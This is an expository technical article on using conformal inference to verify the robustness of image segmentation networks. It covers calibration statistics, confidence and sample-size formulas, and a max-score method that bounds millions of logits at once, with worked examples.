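# Conformal Inference for Verifying the Robustness of Image Segmentation Networks

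## Segmentation networks and the two kinds of guarantee

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, sky or pedestrian. Neural networks are used for this in driving systems, medical imaging and environmental monitoring. Small changes to the input, such as sensor noise, a shadow or deliberate tampering, can change the labels a network produces. Verifying its robustness means establishing which labels stay the same under such changes. For large networks, a proof that covers every possible change often requires too much computation. Conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample of observed errors to bound the next one, gives a weaker guarantee with a manageable amount of computation. An analyst runs the network on several thousand randomly altered copies of an image and derives a region that will contain the output for one more random copy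 with a chosen probability, such as 99.9 percent. The method needs no access to the network's internals and assumes nothing about the shape of the output distribution.

The same statistics also support a quite different guarantee, that a set of candidate labels contains the correct ones. Methods that give either guarantee are called conformal methods for segmentation, so the two are easy to confuse.

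### From image to mask

A segmentation network reads an image and computes, for every pixel, one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The class with the largest logit becomes the pixel's label, and the grid of labels is the segmentation mask. If $y(i,j,l)$ is the logit of class $l$ at row $i$ and column $j$, then

$$\text{mask}(i,j) = \arg\max_l \; y(i,j,l).$$

The word "mask" also serves for the grid of labels that a human annotator draws.

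*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses BiSeNet, a segmentation network with about 12.5 million parameters, and CamVid, a collection of annotated street scenes filmed from a car. Each image has 720 by 960 pixels and three colour channels, so the network takes 2,073,600 input numbers. It outputs a logit for each of 12 classes at each of the 691,200 pixels, or 8,294,400 logits in total, whereas a classifier that sorted whole images into the same 12 classes would output only 12.

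In *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the last step with the pixel at row 111 and column 523. Its logits are 0.6923 for sky, 0.5236 for tree, 0.1236 for building and −1.236 for pedestrian. The mask labels the pixel as sky because sky has the largest logit, but it doesn't show that the lead over tree is only 0.17.

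### Perturbation sets and reachable sets

A robustness claim has to specify the changes it is about. The perturbation set, written $\mathbf{I}$, contains all the altered versions of one image $x$ that the claim covers. A common way to define it is "image plus weighted noise images":

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \lambda_i \, x_i^{\text{noise}}, \qquad \underline{\lambda}_i \le \lambda_i \le \overline{\lambda}_i .$$

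Each noise image is a fixed pattern, and the coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how much of it to add, within stated bounds. With a single noise image of uniform grey, the set holds brighter and darker versions of the photograph. Hashemi and colleagues picked pixels whose red, green and blue values all exceeded 150 out of 255, and let each noise image darken one channel of one such pixel. For one CamVid picture they picked 41,472 pixels, 6 percent of the frame, giving 124,416 independent coefficients, one for each channel of each pixel. In other experiments the set was a ball, containing every image within a given distance of the original.

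Some everyday changes, such as rotation, do not fit the formula. If the noise image is the difference between a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, adding half of it produces a double exposure rather than half the rotation. Sampling-based methods can handle such changes because they only need a way to draw altered images at random.

Let $f$ be the function from images to logits. A deterministic reachable set is a set $\mathbf{R}$ that contains $f(x')$ for every $x'$ in $\mathbf{I}$. It may also contain points that $f$ does not produce from any image in $\mathbf{I}$. If the sky logit at some pixel exceeds that pixel's other logits everywhere in $\mathbf{R}$, then the network labels that pixel sky for every image in $\mathbf{I}$.

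The probabilistic version needs one more ingredient, a sampling distribution $\mathcal{W}$ over the perturbation set. A probabilistic reachable set $\mathbf{R}^{\epsilon}$ satisfies

$$\Pr_{x' \sim \mathcal{W}}\left[\, f(x') \in \mathbf{R}^{\epsilon} \,\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon .$$

The guarantee therefore depends on both $\mathcal{W}$ and $\mathbf{I}$. If two analysts consider the same perturbations but sample them differently, the guarantee for one analyst's set may not hold under the other's sampling.

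In practice, the guarantee also involves a second probability, because the analyst computes the set from a random calibration sample, which may be unrepresentative. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a MATLAB toolbox for verifying neural networks, reports both probabilities for an object detector. With at least 99.9 percent confidence over the draw of the calibration set, a fresh input has at least a 99.9 percent chance of producing an output inside the reachable set. The paper adds that such a set "may omit the outputs of some inputs". *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that even a high-probability conformal set need not be close to the full reachable set in Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets are at their worst-matched points. A rare perturbation can produce an output far outside the conformal set.

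### Agreement with itself, agreement with the truth

The reachable set describes only the network's outputs. To derive a statement about labels from it, one has to choose a reference to compare the labels with, and robustness verification and conformal segmentation use different references.

| | Robustness verification | Conformal segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Image | one fixed image | a new image each time |
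| Source of randomness | the perturbation | the choice of image, with its true mask |
| Reference | the network's own prediction on the clean image | the annotated mask |
| True labels | unnecessary | necessary for every calibration image |
| Calibration | repeated for every image | once for a whole collection |

In the verification setting, suppose the method certifies a set $C$ of pixels. Hashemi and colleagues write the resulting claim, up to the confidence level, as

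$$\Pr_{x' \sim \mathcal{W}}\left[\, \text{SSN}(x')(i,j) = \text{SSN}(x)(i,j) \ \text{ for all } (i,j) \in C \,\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon ,$$

where SSN stands for the segmentation network, from image to mask. The network appears on both sides of the equation and the annotator on neither. This makes calibration samples cheap: another one costs one more run of the network. It also makes the statistical assumption unusually safe. Conformal inference requires calibration and test samples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, and an analyst who draws both from the same $\mathcal{W}$ has arranged this by construction. The price is that the result says nothing about the next photograph. NNV3's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the toolbox's documentation, lists the need to recompute the calibration set for each test image as the main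 computational cost.

Conformal segmentation starts from a collection of images with annotated masks. The analyst measures the network's errors against the annotations and uses those errors either to build prediction sets that contain the true label or mask of a new image with a stated probability, or to keep some average error below a limit. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies this kind of calibration to autonomous navigation. Exchangeability here is an assumption about the world, namely that the streets a vehicle will meet resemble those in the collection.

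An imaginary road scene shows how much the two guarantees can differ. At dusk, a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a dark wall. The network labels the pedestrian's pixels as building, with a logit several points above the one for pedestrian. The darkening perturbation set alters only bright pixels, such as those of street lamps, a strip of sky and the white line on the road. Suppose this shifts the logits on the coat by a fraction of a point, and that the top label leads by just as much in the rest of the frame. Every pixel then keeps its label, so a robustness analysis could correctly certify the entire mask even though the pedestrian is missing from it. Drawing more samples would not help, because the calculation does not use the true labels.

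A second network might segment the same street with only small margins between its top two labels. Along the edge of a tree, its logits are 0.69 for sky and 0.52 for tree. A conformal procedure calibrated on annotated street scenes gives these pixels the set {sky, tree}, which contains the true label. Over many streets, the sets reach their target coverage, say 90 percent. But noise that lowers the sky logit by 0.1 and raises the tree logit by 0.1 flips the predicted label. If the whole outline consisted of such pixels, the predicted edge of the tree would shift with small amounts of sensor noise. The coverage guarantee would still hold, because it concerns whether the set contains the true label, not whether the predicted label is stable. Coverage is also an average over streets, so the sets could miss on this particular street.

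In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured the first failure, stable but wrong output, on classifiers, which give a whole image one label. They applied six mild alterations (rotation by two degrees, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) to OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans. The network ResNet-18 classified 62.9 percent of the scans correctly and kept its label under 91.3 percent of the alterations. The second figure is slightly inflated because the rotation left these 28-by-28-pixel images unchanged. Under the other five alterations, the network kept its label about 90 percent of the time. Even if every label change had occurred on a misclassified scan, those scans would still have kept their wrong label about 72 percent of the time.

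Accuracy and stability can move in opposite directions. When Kalita and Singh retrained all the layers of another network, MobileNetV2, instead of only the last one, its accuracy on the scans rose from 65.1 to 73.9 percent, while the share of labels kept fell from 91.8 to 81.3 percent. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, however, accuracy correlated at 0.59 with a consistency score that combines label stability with steadiness of confidence. A robustness figure therefore gives some information about correctness, but much too little to replace an accuracy figure.

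The paper also contains a guarantee that combines features from both columns of the table. Kalita and Singh calibrate on many different images, as in conformal segmentation, but compare each prediction only with the network's own clean prediction. This limits the probability that a new image both receives a "no flip" certificate and then flips. With the limit at 5 percent, they certified 23.2 percent of images on average, and certified images that flipped made up 0.02 percent of all images. Calibration needs no labels when the reference is the network's own clean prediction, whether or not the image is fixed.

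### Where the verification method came from

The conformal approach to verifying segmentation networks comes from control engineering. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied systems that can be simulated but are hard to describe in usable equations, such as an adaptive cruise controller and a quadcopter. They drew starting states at random from a given set, recorded the trajectories, and trained a small neural network to predict a trajectory from its starting state. They then computed the reachable set of this surrogate model and widened it by an error margin from conformal inference. The result is a probabilistic flowpipe, a region that contains an entire new trajectory with at least a stated probability. The problem defined above has the same form, with a perturbed image in place of the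 starting state and a vector of logits in place of the trajectory.

The method could not simply be applied to segmentation networks because their outputs are too large. The 2023 version bounded each coordinate of the trajectory separately and added up the failure probabilities. This is acceptable for a few hundred coordinates, but a CamVid image has 8,294,400 logits. An overall guarantee of 99.9 percent would limit each logit's failure probability to about one in eight billion, and calibrating to that level would take more than eight billion samples.

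The intermediate steps dealt partly with this and partly with changing conditions. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024), by Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, reduced the amount of data the analysis needs and used the saving for a form of conformal inference that tolerates differences between the simulated system and the real one. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) added principal component analysis, which describes data using the few directions in which they vary most. Hashemi and colleagues report that Jeary and colleagues had applied conformal inference to the robustness of image classifiers by 2024.

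*Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks* (2021) extended deterministic reachability to segmentation networks, which required working out how sets of values pass through the up-sampling layers that enlarge a coarse internal grid. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) extended the conformal approach to the same networks. It came from a Vanderbilt University group that included Hashemi and Taylor Johnson, who also worked on the 2021 paper. In 2026, Tumlin and colleagues built the conformal method into NNV3 as a probabilistic mode alongside the deterministic one.

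## How calibration turns samples into a guarantee

Every version of the conformal approach, from the 2023 flowpipes to NNV3, uses the same short calculation on sorted numbers. The analyst first fixes a rule that gives each network output a single number, the nonconformity score, which grows as the output moves away from what earlier samples suggested. How to compress millions of logits into one number is a separate problem; the calculation only requires that the rule be fixed before calibration begins. The analyst then draws $m$ new perturbed images, called the calibration set, runs the network on each and computes the scores. Sorted, the scores are $R_1 < R_2 < \dots < R_m$, and the analyst picks one of them, $R_\ell$, as the threshold. The reachable set consists of all outputs with a score of at most $R_\ell$. The remaining step is to calculate how often the next output will score above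 $R_\ell$.

Statisticians call this split conformal inference because it uses one part of the data to build the rule and another to set the threshold. Older papers call it inductive conformal prediction.

### Where the next score falls

Suppose there are nine calibration scores and one new one. If the ten are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It exceeds all nine calibration scores with probability one tenth, so the largest of the nine is a threshold with 90 percent coverage, whatever the scores measure.

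With $m$ calibration scores there are $m+1$ equally likely positions, and the new score is at most $R_\ell$ exactly when it takes one of the lowest $\ell$. Hence

$$\Pr\left[R^{\text{new}} \le R_\ell\right] = \frac{\ell}{m+1}.$$

To reach coverage $1-\epsilon$, the analyst takes the smallest rank that is large enough,

$$\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil .$$

Rounding up makes the coverage exceed the target by less than $1/(m+1)$. If some scores can be equal, coverage may be higher, but it can't drop below the target. The formula also sets a minimum sample size. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and fewer than 999 samples, the required rank is larger than $m$, so no calibration score has that rank. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and the reachable set is the whole output space.

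This guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is taken over both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the new sample. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with a new calibration set and one new perturbation, the new output would fall inside the resulting set in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the repetitions.

### The coverage of one particular threshold

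In practice, the analyst draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and relies on it from then on. That threshold has a fixed coverage, which the analyst does not know and which may be below the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example with 30 calibration scores and a target of 90 percent. About 15 percent of calibration sets produce a threshold with coverage below 85 percent, and about 4 percent produce one with coverage below 80 percent.

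Vovk (2012) found similar variation in real data in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. He randomly split 4,601 emails into training, calibration and test sets, with 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and set a target error rate of 5 percent. Over eight such splits, the observed rate ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 percent. Some of this spread comes from the limited size of the test sets.

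How much coverage varies between calibration sets has an exact answer when the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Let $F$ be its cumulative distribution function, so that $F(r)$ is the probability of a score of at most $r$. The coverage of the threshold is then $F(R_\ell)$. Applying $F$ to every score keeps their order and turns them into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the $\ell$-th smallest of $m$ uniform numbers. For that number to lie near $u$, $\ell-1$ of the others must fall below $u$ and $m-\ell$ above it, which gives the density

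$$\frac{m!}{(\ell-1)!\,(m-\ell)!}\; u^{\ell-1}(1-u)^{m-\ell}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $m+1-\ell$. Its mean is $\ell/(m+1)$, the marginal coverage from before.

The confidence, meaning the probability that coverage reaches $1-\epsilon$, follows by counting. Call the top region the range of scores that only a fraction $\epsilon$ of all draws reach. The threshold falls short of its target exactly when it lies below this region, and that happens when at most $m-\ell$ calibration scores landed inside it. Each score lands there independently with probability $\epsilon$, so

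$$1 - \text{confidence} \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{m-\ell} \binom{m}{i}\, \epsilon^{i} (1-\epsilon)^{m-i}.$$

Hashemi and colleagues write the same quantity as a value of the Beta distribution function and state their results in the two-level form

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr\left[R^{\text{new}} \le R_\ell\right] > 1-\epsilon\Big] > 1 - \text{betacdf}_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\, m+1-\ell).$$

The inner probability is over the new perturbation, with the threshold fixed, and the outer probability is over the calibration set. Vovk proved the binomial version in 2012 and noted that it follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions, which statisticians had developed by the 1950s. If the scores are discrete, the equality becomes a bound, and the guarantee is at least as strong.

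### Working the numbers

Hashemi and colleagues calibrate with $m = 8{,}000$ samples for most of their networks and aim for coverage of 0.999. The marginal rule sets the threshold at the score of rank $\lceil 8{,}001 \times 0.999 \rceil = 7{,}993$, which leaves seven scores above it. On average, eight of the 8,000 samples fall in the top 0.1 percent of the score distribution, and the threshold is too low whenever seven or fewer do. The confidence that it reaches the target coverage is therefore only about 0.55. Similarly, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, calculate that with 100 samples and a target of 95 percent, the marginal rule falls short 43.6 percent of the time.

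The remedy is a higher rank. At rank 7,999 only one score stays above the threshold, and the set falls short only if at most one of 8,000 draws landed where eight were likely:

$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{7999} \approx 0.0030 .$$

The confidence is therefore 0.997, as Hashemi and colleagues report. Raising it to 0.999 with one score still above the threshold requires 9,230 samples.

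| Calibration samples | Rank of threshold | Scores above it | Coverage target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.632 |
| 8,000 | 7,993 | 7 | 0.999 | 0.547 |
| 8,000 | 7,999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.9997 |
| 9,230 | 9,229 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 921 | 920 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

The row with 921 samples corresponds to an experiment by Hashemi and colleagues on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. Their table lists its confidence as 0.997, but the formula gives 0.99902. The lower figure may be a misprint, but it does not overstate the confidence. The intended figure was probably 0.999, because 920 samples are the fewest that reach it at this coverage with one score above the threshold.

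Using the largest score as the threshold would give the 8,000-sample experiments a confidence above 0.999 without more samples, but a single extreme output would then set the size of the whole reachable set. Leaving a few scores above the threshold protects against this but takes more data. With ten scores above it, and coverage and confidence both at 0.999, about 24,100 samples would be required. Huang and colleagues leave as many scores above the threshold as the binomial formula permits for the given sample size and the two targets. Coverage of $1-\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ requires at least $\ln\delta / \ln(1-\epsilon)$ samples, rounded up, or 59 when $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5 percent and 6,905 when both are 0.1 percent.

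By the same expression, the minimum number of samples grows much faster with coverage than with confidence. Raising the confidence from 0.999 to 0.999999 doubles the minimum to 13,809 samples, while raising the coverage by the same amount instead multiplies the original minimum by a thousand, to 6.9 million.

Being able to raise confidence with relatively few extra samples matters when a study covers many images, because each image needs its own calibration set and any set could give less than the intended coverage. Hashemi and colleagues average their results over 200 test images. At a confidence of 0.997 per image, and with independent calibration sets, the probability that all 200 reachable sets attain 99.9 percent coverage is only about 0.55. Using roughly 15,000 samples per image, again with one score above each threshold, would raise that probability to 0.999.

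Looser formulas can greatly overstate how many samples the method needs. Vovk also derived a simple bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, and called it "somewhat crude". It requires more than $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ samples, or about 3.45 million for coverage and confidence of 0.999. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives a better explicit condition, under which $m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(r + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ samples suffice when $r$ scores are above the threshold. At the same coverage and confidence, with $r=1$, this gives 15,816 samples, compared with the exact requirement of 9,230.

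Checking a stated coverage by experiment takes more draws than calibration. At rank 7,999, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.00018, according to the variance given in NNV3's documentation. A test on 10,000 fresh perturbations adds a sampling error of about 0.00016, almost as large as the variation it is supposed to detect. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), test-set noise becomes negligible at a million draws. Hashemi and colleagues used that number for the one case they checked in this way.

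### Exchangeable or independent

The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeability, because its proof uses only the fact that all positions are equally likely. The Beta distribution and the confidence formula need the stronger assumption that the scores are independent and come from the same distribution.

Exchangeability guarantees marginal coverage, but it doesn't ensure that coverage given the calibration set follows the Beta distribution. Suppose we shuffle ten cards numbered 1 to 10, use the first nine as the calibration set, and treat the tenth as the new score. The cards are exchangeable, so the highest of the nine is a valid threshold with marginal coverage of 90 percent. But the nine cards determine the tenth, so the threshold is certain to cover it if the 10 is among the nine and certain to fail otherwise. One deal in ten therefore has zero coverage, which has probability zero under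 the Beta distribution.

In their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace the problem to concentration. As the sample grows, the quantiles of independent scores concentrate around the true quantiles of their distribution, but those of merely exchangeable scores need not. Exchangeability alone still gives a weaker guarantee. If the threshold is the 7,999th smallest of 8,000 scores, the probability that a new score exceeds it averages 2/8,001 over all calibration sets. By Markov's inequality, that probability is 0.001 or more for at most a quarter of the sets, so this argument gives a confidence of 0.75 rather than 0.997.

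The deck is also special because it is finite. In an infinite sequence of exchangeable scores without ties, the long-run fraction below the threshold again follows the Beta distribution, a result that Ramos and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Marques.

In robustness verification the analyst draws each perturbation separately, so the scores are independent as well as exchangeable.

Even when the draws are independent, the guarantee can fail if the score rule depends on the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an exercise in which someone calibrates two models, keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data and uses its threshold. Each threshold was valid before the choice, but the chosen model's threshold no longer guarantees the promised coverage, because the calibration data was also used to choose the model.

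### What "distribution-free" means

The calculation does not use the shape of $F$. Whether the scores follow a bell curve, have several peaks or include occasional enormous values, the coverage at rank 7,999 of 8,000 follows the same Beta distribution. This holds at this sample size, not only in the limit of large samples. The method would be unusable if it required the shape of $F$, because nobody can write down the distribution of a segmentation network's outputs over a perturbation set.

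The shape of the score distribution affects the size of the reachable set. If scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the second largest of 8,000 is 8.6 on average. If the probability of a score exceeding $x$ is instead $1/x$, for $x$ above 1, half of the scores are below 2, but the second largest of 8,000 averages 8,000. Both thresholds have a confidence of 0.997 for 99.9 percent coverage, but the second would almost certainly make the set too large to establish anything about labels. A poor score rule also makes the set too large to be useful, even though the guarantee still holds.

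"Distribution-free" means the method works for any sampling distribution $\mathcal{W}$, but coverage still refers to new draws from the same $\mathcal{W}$ that supplied the calibration set.

The NNV3 documentation states that its guarantee "holds for any calibration dataset sampled from distribution $\mathcal{D}$", which is too strong if read literally. In its example with 100,000 samples, about one calibration set in 2,000 gives coverage below 0.9999, and the analyst cannot tell from the scores whether theirs is such a set.

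### Hold-out tests and scenario optimization

A more familiar way to check a reachable set is the hold-out method. The analyst fixes the set, draws $M$ fresh perturbations and counts the outputs that escape. If $k$ escape, the binomial formula gives the largest escape probability compatible with that count. The arithmetic is the same as in conformal calibration. With one escape in 8,000, the escape probability is at most 0.001 with 0.997 confidence, which matches the result for rank 7,999.

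A hold-out test and conformal calibration differ only in what is fixed first. A hold-out test fixes the set and then uses the data to count the escapes, whereas conformal calibration fixes the number of scores above the threshold and then uses the data to determine the size of the set. An analyst who looks at the sorted scores, decides that three of them are outliers and then quotes the confidence for a fixed count of three has confused the two procedures. O'Sullivan and colleagues find this error in a 2024 paper on neural reachable tubes by Lin and Bansal, who set the number of discarded samples after observing them.

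*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) repairs the conformal bound so that it holds for every possible count at once, by dividing the permitted failure probability among all $m+1$ counts. If one of 8,000 outputs escapes and the analyst wants a confidence of 0.999, the hold-out method bounds the escape probability at about 0.0012, while the repaired conformal bound is looser, at about 0.0024. The hold-out test is therefore better for a set that already exists. Conformal calibration is useful when the size of the set is still undecided, because it gives a size that meets a target chosen in advance.

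Control engineers arrived at the same formulas through scenario optimization, which minimizes an objective subject to one constraint per random sample, possibly after discarding a few samples, and then bounds the probability that the solution violates the next sample's constraint. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that conformal calibration is a problem of this kind whose only variable is the threshold. Each constraint requires one score to be no larger than the threshold, and the analyst discards the $r = m - \ell$ highest scores. For independent samples without ties, the theory of scenario optimization then gives a violation probability that follows a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $m-r$. This agrees with the coverage distribution derived above, since the violation probability is one minus the coverage. A follow-up with the same main title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario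 Optimization* (2026), extends the link to more general procedures that sample and discard, and describes the gain as "primarily interpretive" rather than a stronger bound.

The comparison does explain why conformal methods calibrate only one number. In scenario optimization with $d$ adjustable variables and no discarded samples, the binomial sum runs up to $d-1$ instead of stopping at zero. Coverage and confidence of 0.999 require 6,905 samples with one variable and about 22,650 with ten. Fitting a separate interval width for each of CamVid's 8,294,400 logits with 8,000 samples would mean about a thousand times as many variables as samples, and the bound would guarantee nothing. The widths therefore have to come from other data, leaving calibration to set only a common scale factor.

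## Reducing millions of outputs to one score

Calibration sets a threshold for one number per output, but a robustness claim about a mask concerns every pixel. Bounding every logit separately and adding up the failure probabilities, as in the 2023 flowpipe method, would take billions of samples. The addition rests on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. Calibrating each of the 691,200 pixels as a unit would shorten the sum, but for a total failure probability of 0.001, each pixel could still fail with a probability of at most

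$$\frac{0.001}{691{,}200} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9}.$$

At a confidence of 0.999, the minimum sample size $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\epsilon)$ is then about 4.8 billion for a single pixel. To have that confidence in all the pixels' thresholds at once, the analyst must also divide $\delta$ among the pixels, which raises the minimum to 14 billion. Hashemi and colleagues use about 12,000 samples per CamVid image and need 18.3 minutes on average. At that rate, 14 billion samples would take about 40 years for one image. Calibrating blocks of pixels instead of single pixels reduces the number of terms in the sum, but the blocks' failure probabilities still add up.

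The union bound also gives higher coverage than necessary when failures tend to occur together. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured this on a much smaller problem, predicting a simulated pedestrian's position at 20 successive moments. For an overall target of 95 percent, the union bound requires 99.75 percent at each moment. With only 646 trajectories for calibration, the threshold at each moment had to be the largest calibration error. Over 100 trials, the regions contained the whole path 99.45 percent of the time on average. Cleaveland and colleagues then calibrated a single score instead, the largest weighted error over the 20 moments. The regions became much smaller, and their average coverage was 95.58 percent. Hashemi and colleagues adapted this score to segmentation networks.

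### One score for the whole output

The analyst first draws $t$ perturbed images as training data, runs the network on them and writes each output as a vector of $n$ logits. For CamVid, $t$ is 4,000 and $n$ is 8,294,400. The mean of these vectors is the centre $c$. Each logit also gets a scale, which is the largest distance from the centre that it reached in training:

$$\tau_k = \max\left(\tau^*, \; \max_{j=1,\dots,t} \left|y_j^{\text{train}}(k) - c(k)\right|\right).$$

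$\tau^*$ is the minimum scale, set at one hundred-thousandth of the average absolute deviation over all logits and training outputs. Without it, a logit that stayed constant in training would have a scale of zero, and the next step would divide by zero.

The analyst then draws the calibration set and gives each of its outputs $y$ the score

$$R(y) = \max_{k=1,\dots,n} \frac{|y(k) - c(k)|}{\tau_k}.$$

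A score of 0.8 means the logit that moved furthest, relative to its scale, moved 80 percent of the way to its training limit. A score above 1 means at least one logit moved beyond its training limit.

One threshold on this score bounds every logit, because a maximum is at most $R_\ell$ exactly when each of its terms is:

$$R(y) \le R_\ell \iff c(k) - \tau_k R_\ell \;\le\; y(k) \;\le\; c(k) + \tau_k R_\ell \quad \text{for all } k.$$

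Both sides describe the same event, so they have the same probability. If the threshold has 99.9 percent coverage with confidence 0.997, then all 8,294,400 logits of a new output lie in their intervals simultaneously, with the same coverage and confidence. The intervals form a box, or hyper-rectangle, whose half-width along each logit is that logit's scale times the threshold. The proof does not add up probabilities across logits, so the required number of samples does not grow with the number of logits.

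Reducing many outputs to one score also works for sets meant to contain the annotated mask. *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (Davenport, 2024) obtains thresholds from the largest transformed logit scores inside and outside the true masks. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a model that votes over noisy copies of its input, instead has to correct for testing many pixels.

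### An example with three logits

Suppose an image has one pixel and three classes: sky, tree and building. Three training runs give the logits (0.60, 0.46, 0.10), (0.70, 0.50, 0.08) and (0.80, 0.54, 0.12). The centre is therefore (0.70, 0.50, 0.10), and the scales are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. The floor is about 0.0000004 and plays no role. Four calibration runs then give these scores:

| Sky, tree, building | Scaled deviations | Score |
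|---|---|---|
| 0.82, 0.54, 0.110 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.65, 0.44, 0.090 | 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.72, 0.52, 0.100 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.66, 0.49, 0.118 | 0.4, 0.25, 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the largest score as the threshold, marginal coverage is four fifths. Multiplying the scales by 1.5 gives half-widths of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.03, so the box spans 0.55 to 0.85 for sky, 0.44 to 0.56 for tree and 0.07 to 0.13 for building.

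Without scales, the threshold would be the largest raw deviation, which is sky's 0.12 in the first calibration run. Every logit would then get an interval of plus or minus 0.12, and the interval for building would be four times as wide as in the scaled box. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, describe this as the general weakness of unscaled scores, because the noisiest output sets the width for all the others.

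Even after scaling, the box is still too loose to determine the label. Sky can fall to 0.55 and tree can rise to 0.56, so the box does not rule out tree overtaking sky, even though sky led tree by at least 0.14 in all seven runs.

### Why the scales need their own data

If the scales also came from the calibration outputs, the score rule would depend on the calibration set and the guarantee could fail, possibly by a wide margin with millions of logits. Suppose the analyst sets each logit's scale to its largest deviation among 8,000 calibration outputs. No calibration score can then exceed 1, so neither can the threshold. Each logit of a new output has a 1 in 8,001 chance of deviating more than it did in any calibration run, so on average about 1,037 of the 8,294,400 logits fall outside their intervals. If the logits varied independently, practically every new output would leave the box, although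 the rank formula gives a nominal coverage of 99.9 percent. If they all moved together, few outputs would leave it. The analyst cannot rely on either case, but taking the scales from separate training data keeps the guarantee valid in both.

If the centre and scales are computed from separate training data, they are constants once that data is fixed, so the score is a fixed function of the output. Perturbations drawn independently from the same distribution then have independent scores with a common distribution, as Huang and colleagues argue for trajectories. The training perturbations can come from a different distribution without affecting the guarantee, though a poor match makes the scales less suitable and the box larger.

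Splitting the data is a greater drawback when data are limited. Cleaveland and colleagues also tested their method on altitude predictions for a simulated F-16 fighter jet, with 1,000 trajectories to divide between choosing weights and calibrating. Using 400 instead of 100 for the weights made the regions slightly smaller but increased the standard deviation of the coverage from about 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points. Fan and Sesia avoid the split by estimating the scales from the calibration data and the unknown new output together, which preserves exchangeability, and then allowing for the values that the new output might take. Their method is useful when each sample requires a new measurement or annotation, but less useful in robustness verification, where samples are easy to generate.

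### Why the box is loose

Coverage depends only on the rank of the threshold and the number of calibration samples, so the number of logits does not affect it. More logits do tend to make the box larger, because a maximum over more logits tends to be larger.

With 4,000 training outputs from the same sampling distribution, a new CamVid output would have on average at least 2,000 logits beyond their training limits, by the same count as before. The threshold must cover the largest deviation in nearly every output, so it depends on how often large deviations occur and how strongly the logits move together. Suppose each logit, measured in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution independently of the others. The threshold for 99.9 percent coverage is then 3.3 for one logit and 6.4 for all 8,294,400, so the intervals roughly double in width. If the absolute deviations are still independent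 but follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 22.8. In either case, the threshold would stay at its one-logit value if all logits always deviated by the same amount in these units.

These figures also show that the maximum score needs fewer samples than the union bound and, when logits move together, gives narrower intervals. For independent logits, the widths would be almost the same. Cleaveland and colleagues saw a larger improvement for pedestrians than for the jet, and they suspect this is because the pedestrian errors had a longer tail of large values. The union bound uses a stricter quantile at each time step, and a long tail makes that quantile much larger.

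A second source of looseness is the shape of the box. In the three-logit example, sky and tree usually rose and fell together, which preserved sky's lead. But the box also includes sky's lowest value paired with tree's highest, although no run came close to that pair. Applying the same score to differences between logits would help. With sky's lead over tree and its lead over building in place of the three logits, the same seven runs give a range of 0.12 to 0.28 for the lead over tree and 0.47 to 0.73 for the lead over building. Sky then has the highest logit throughout the set, again with a marginal coverage of four fifths.

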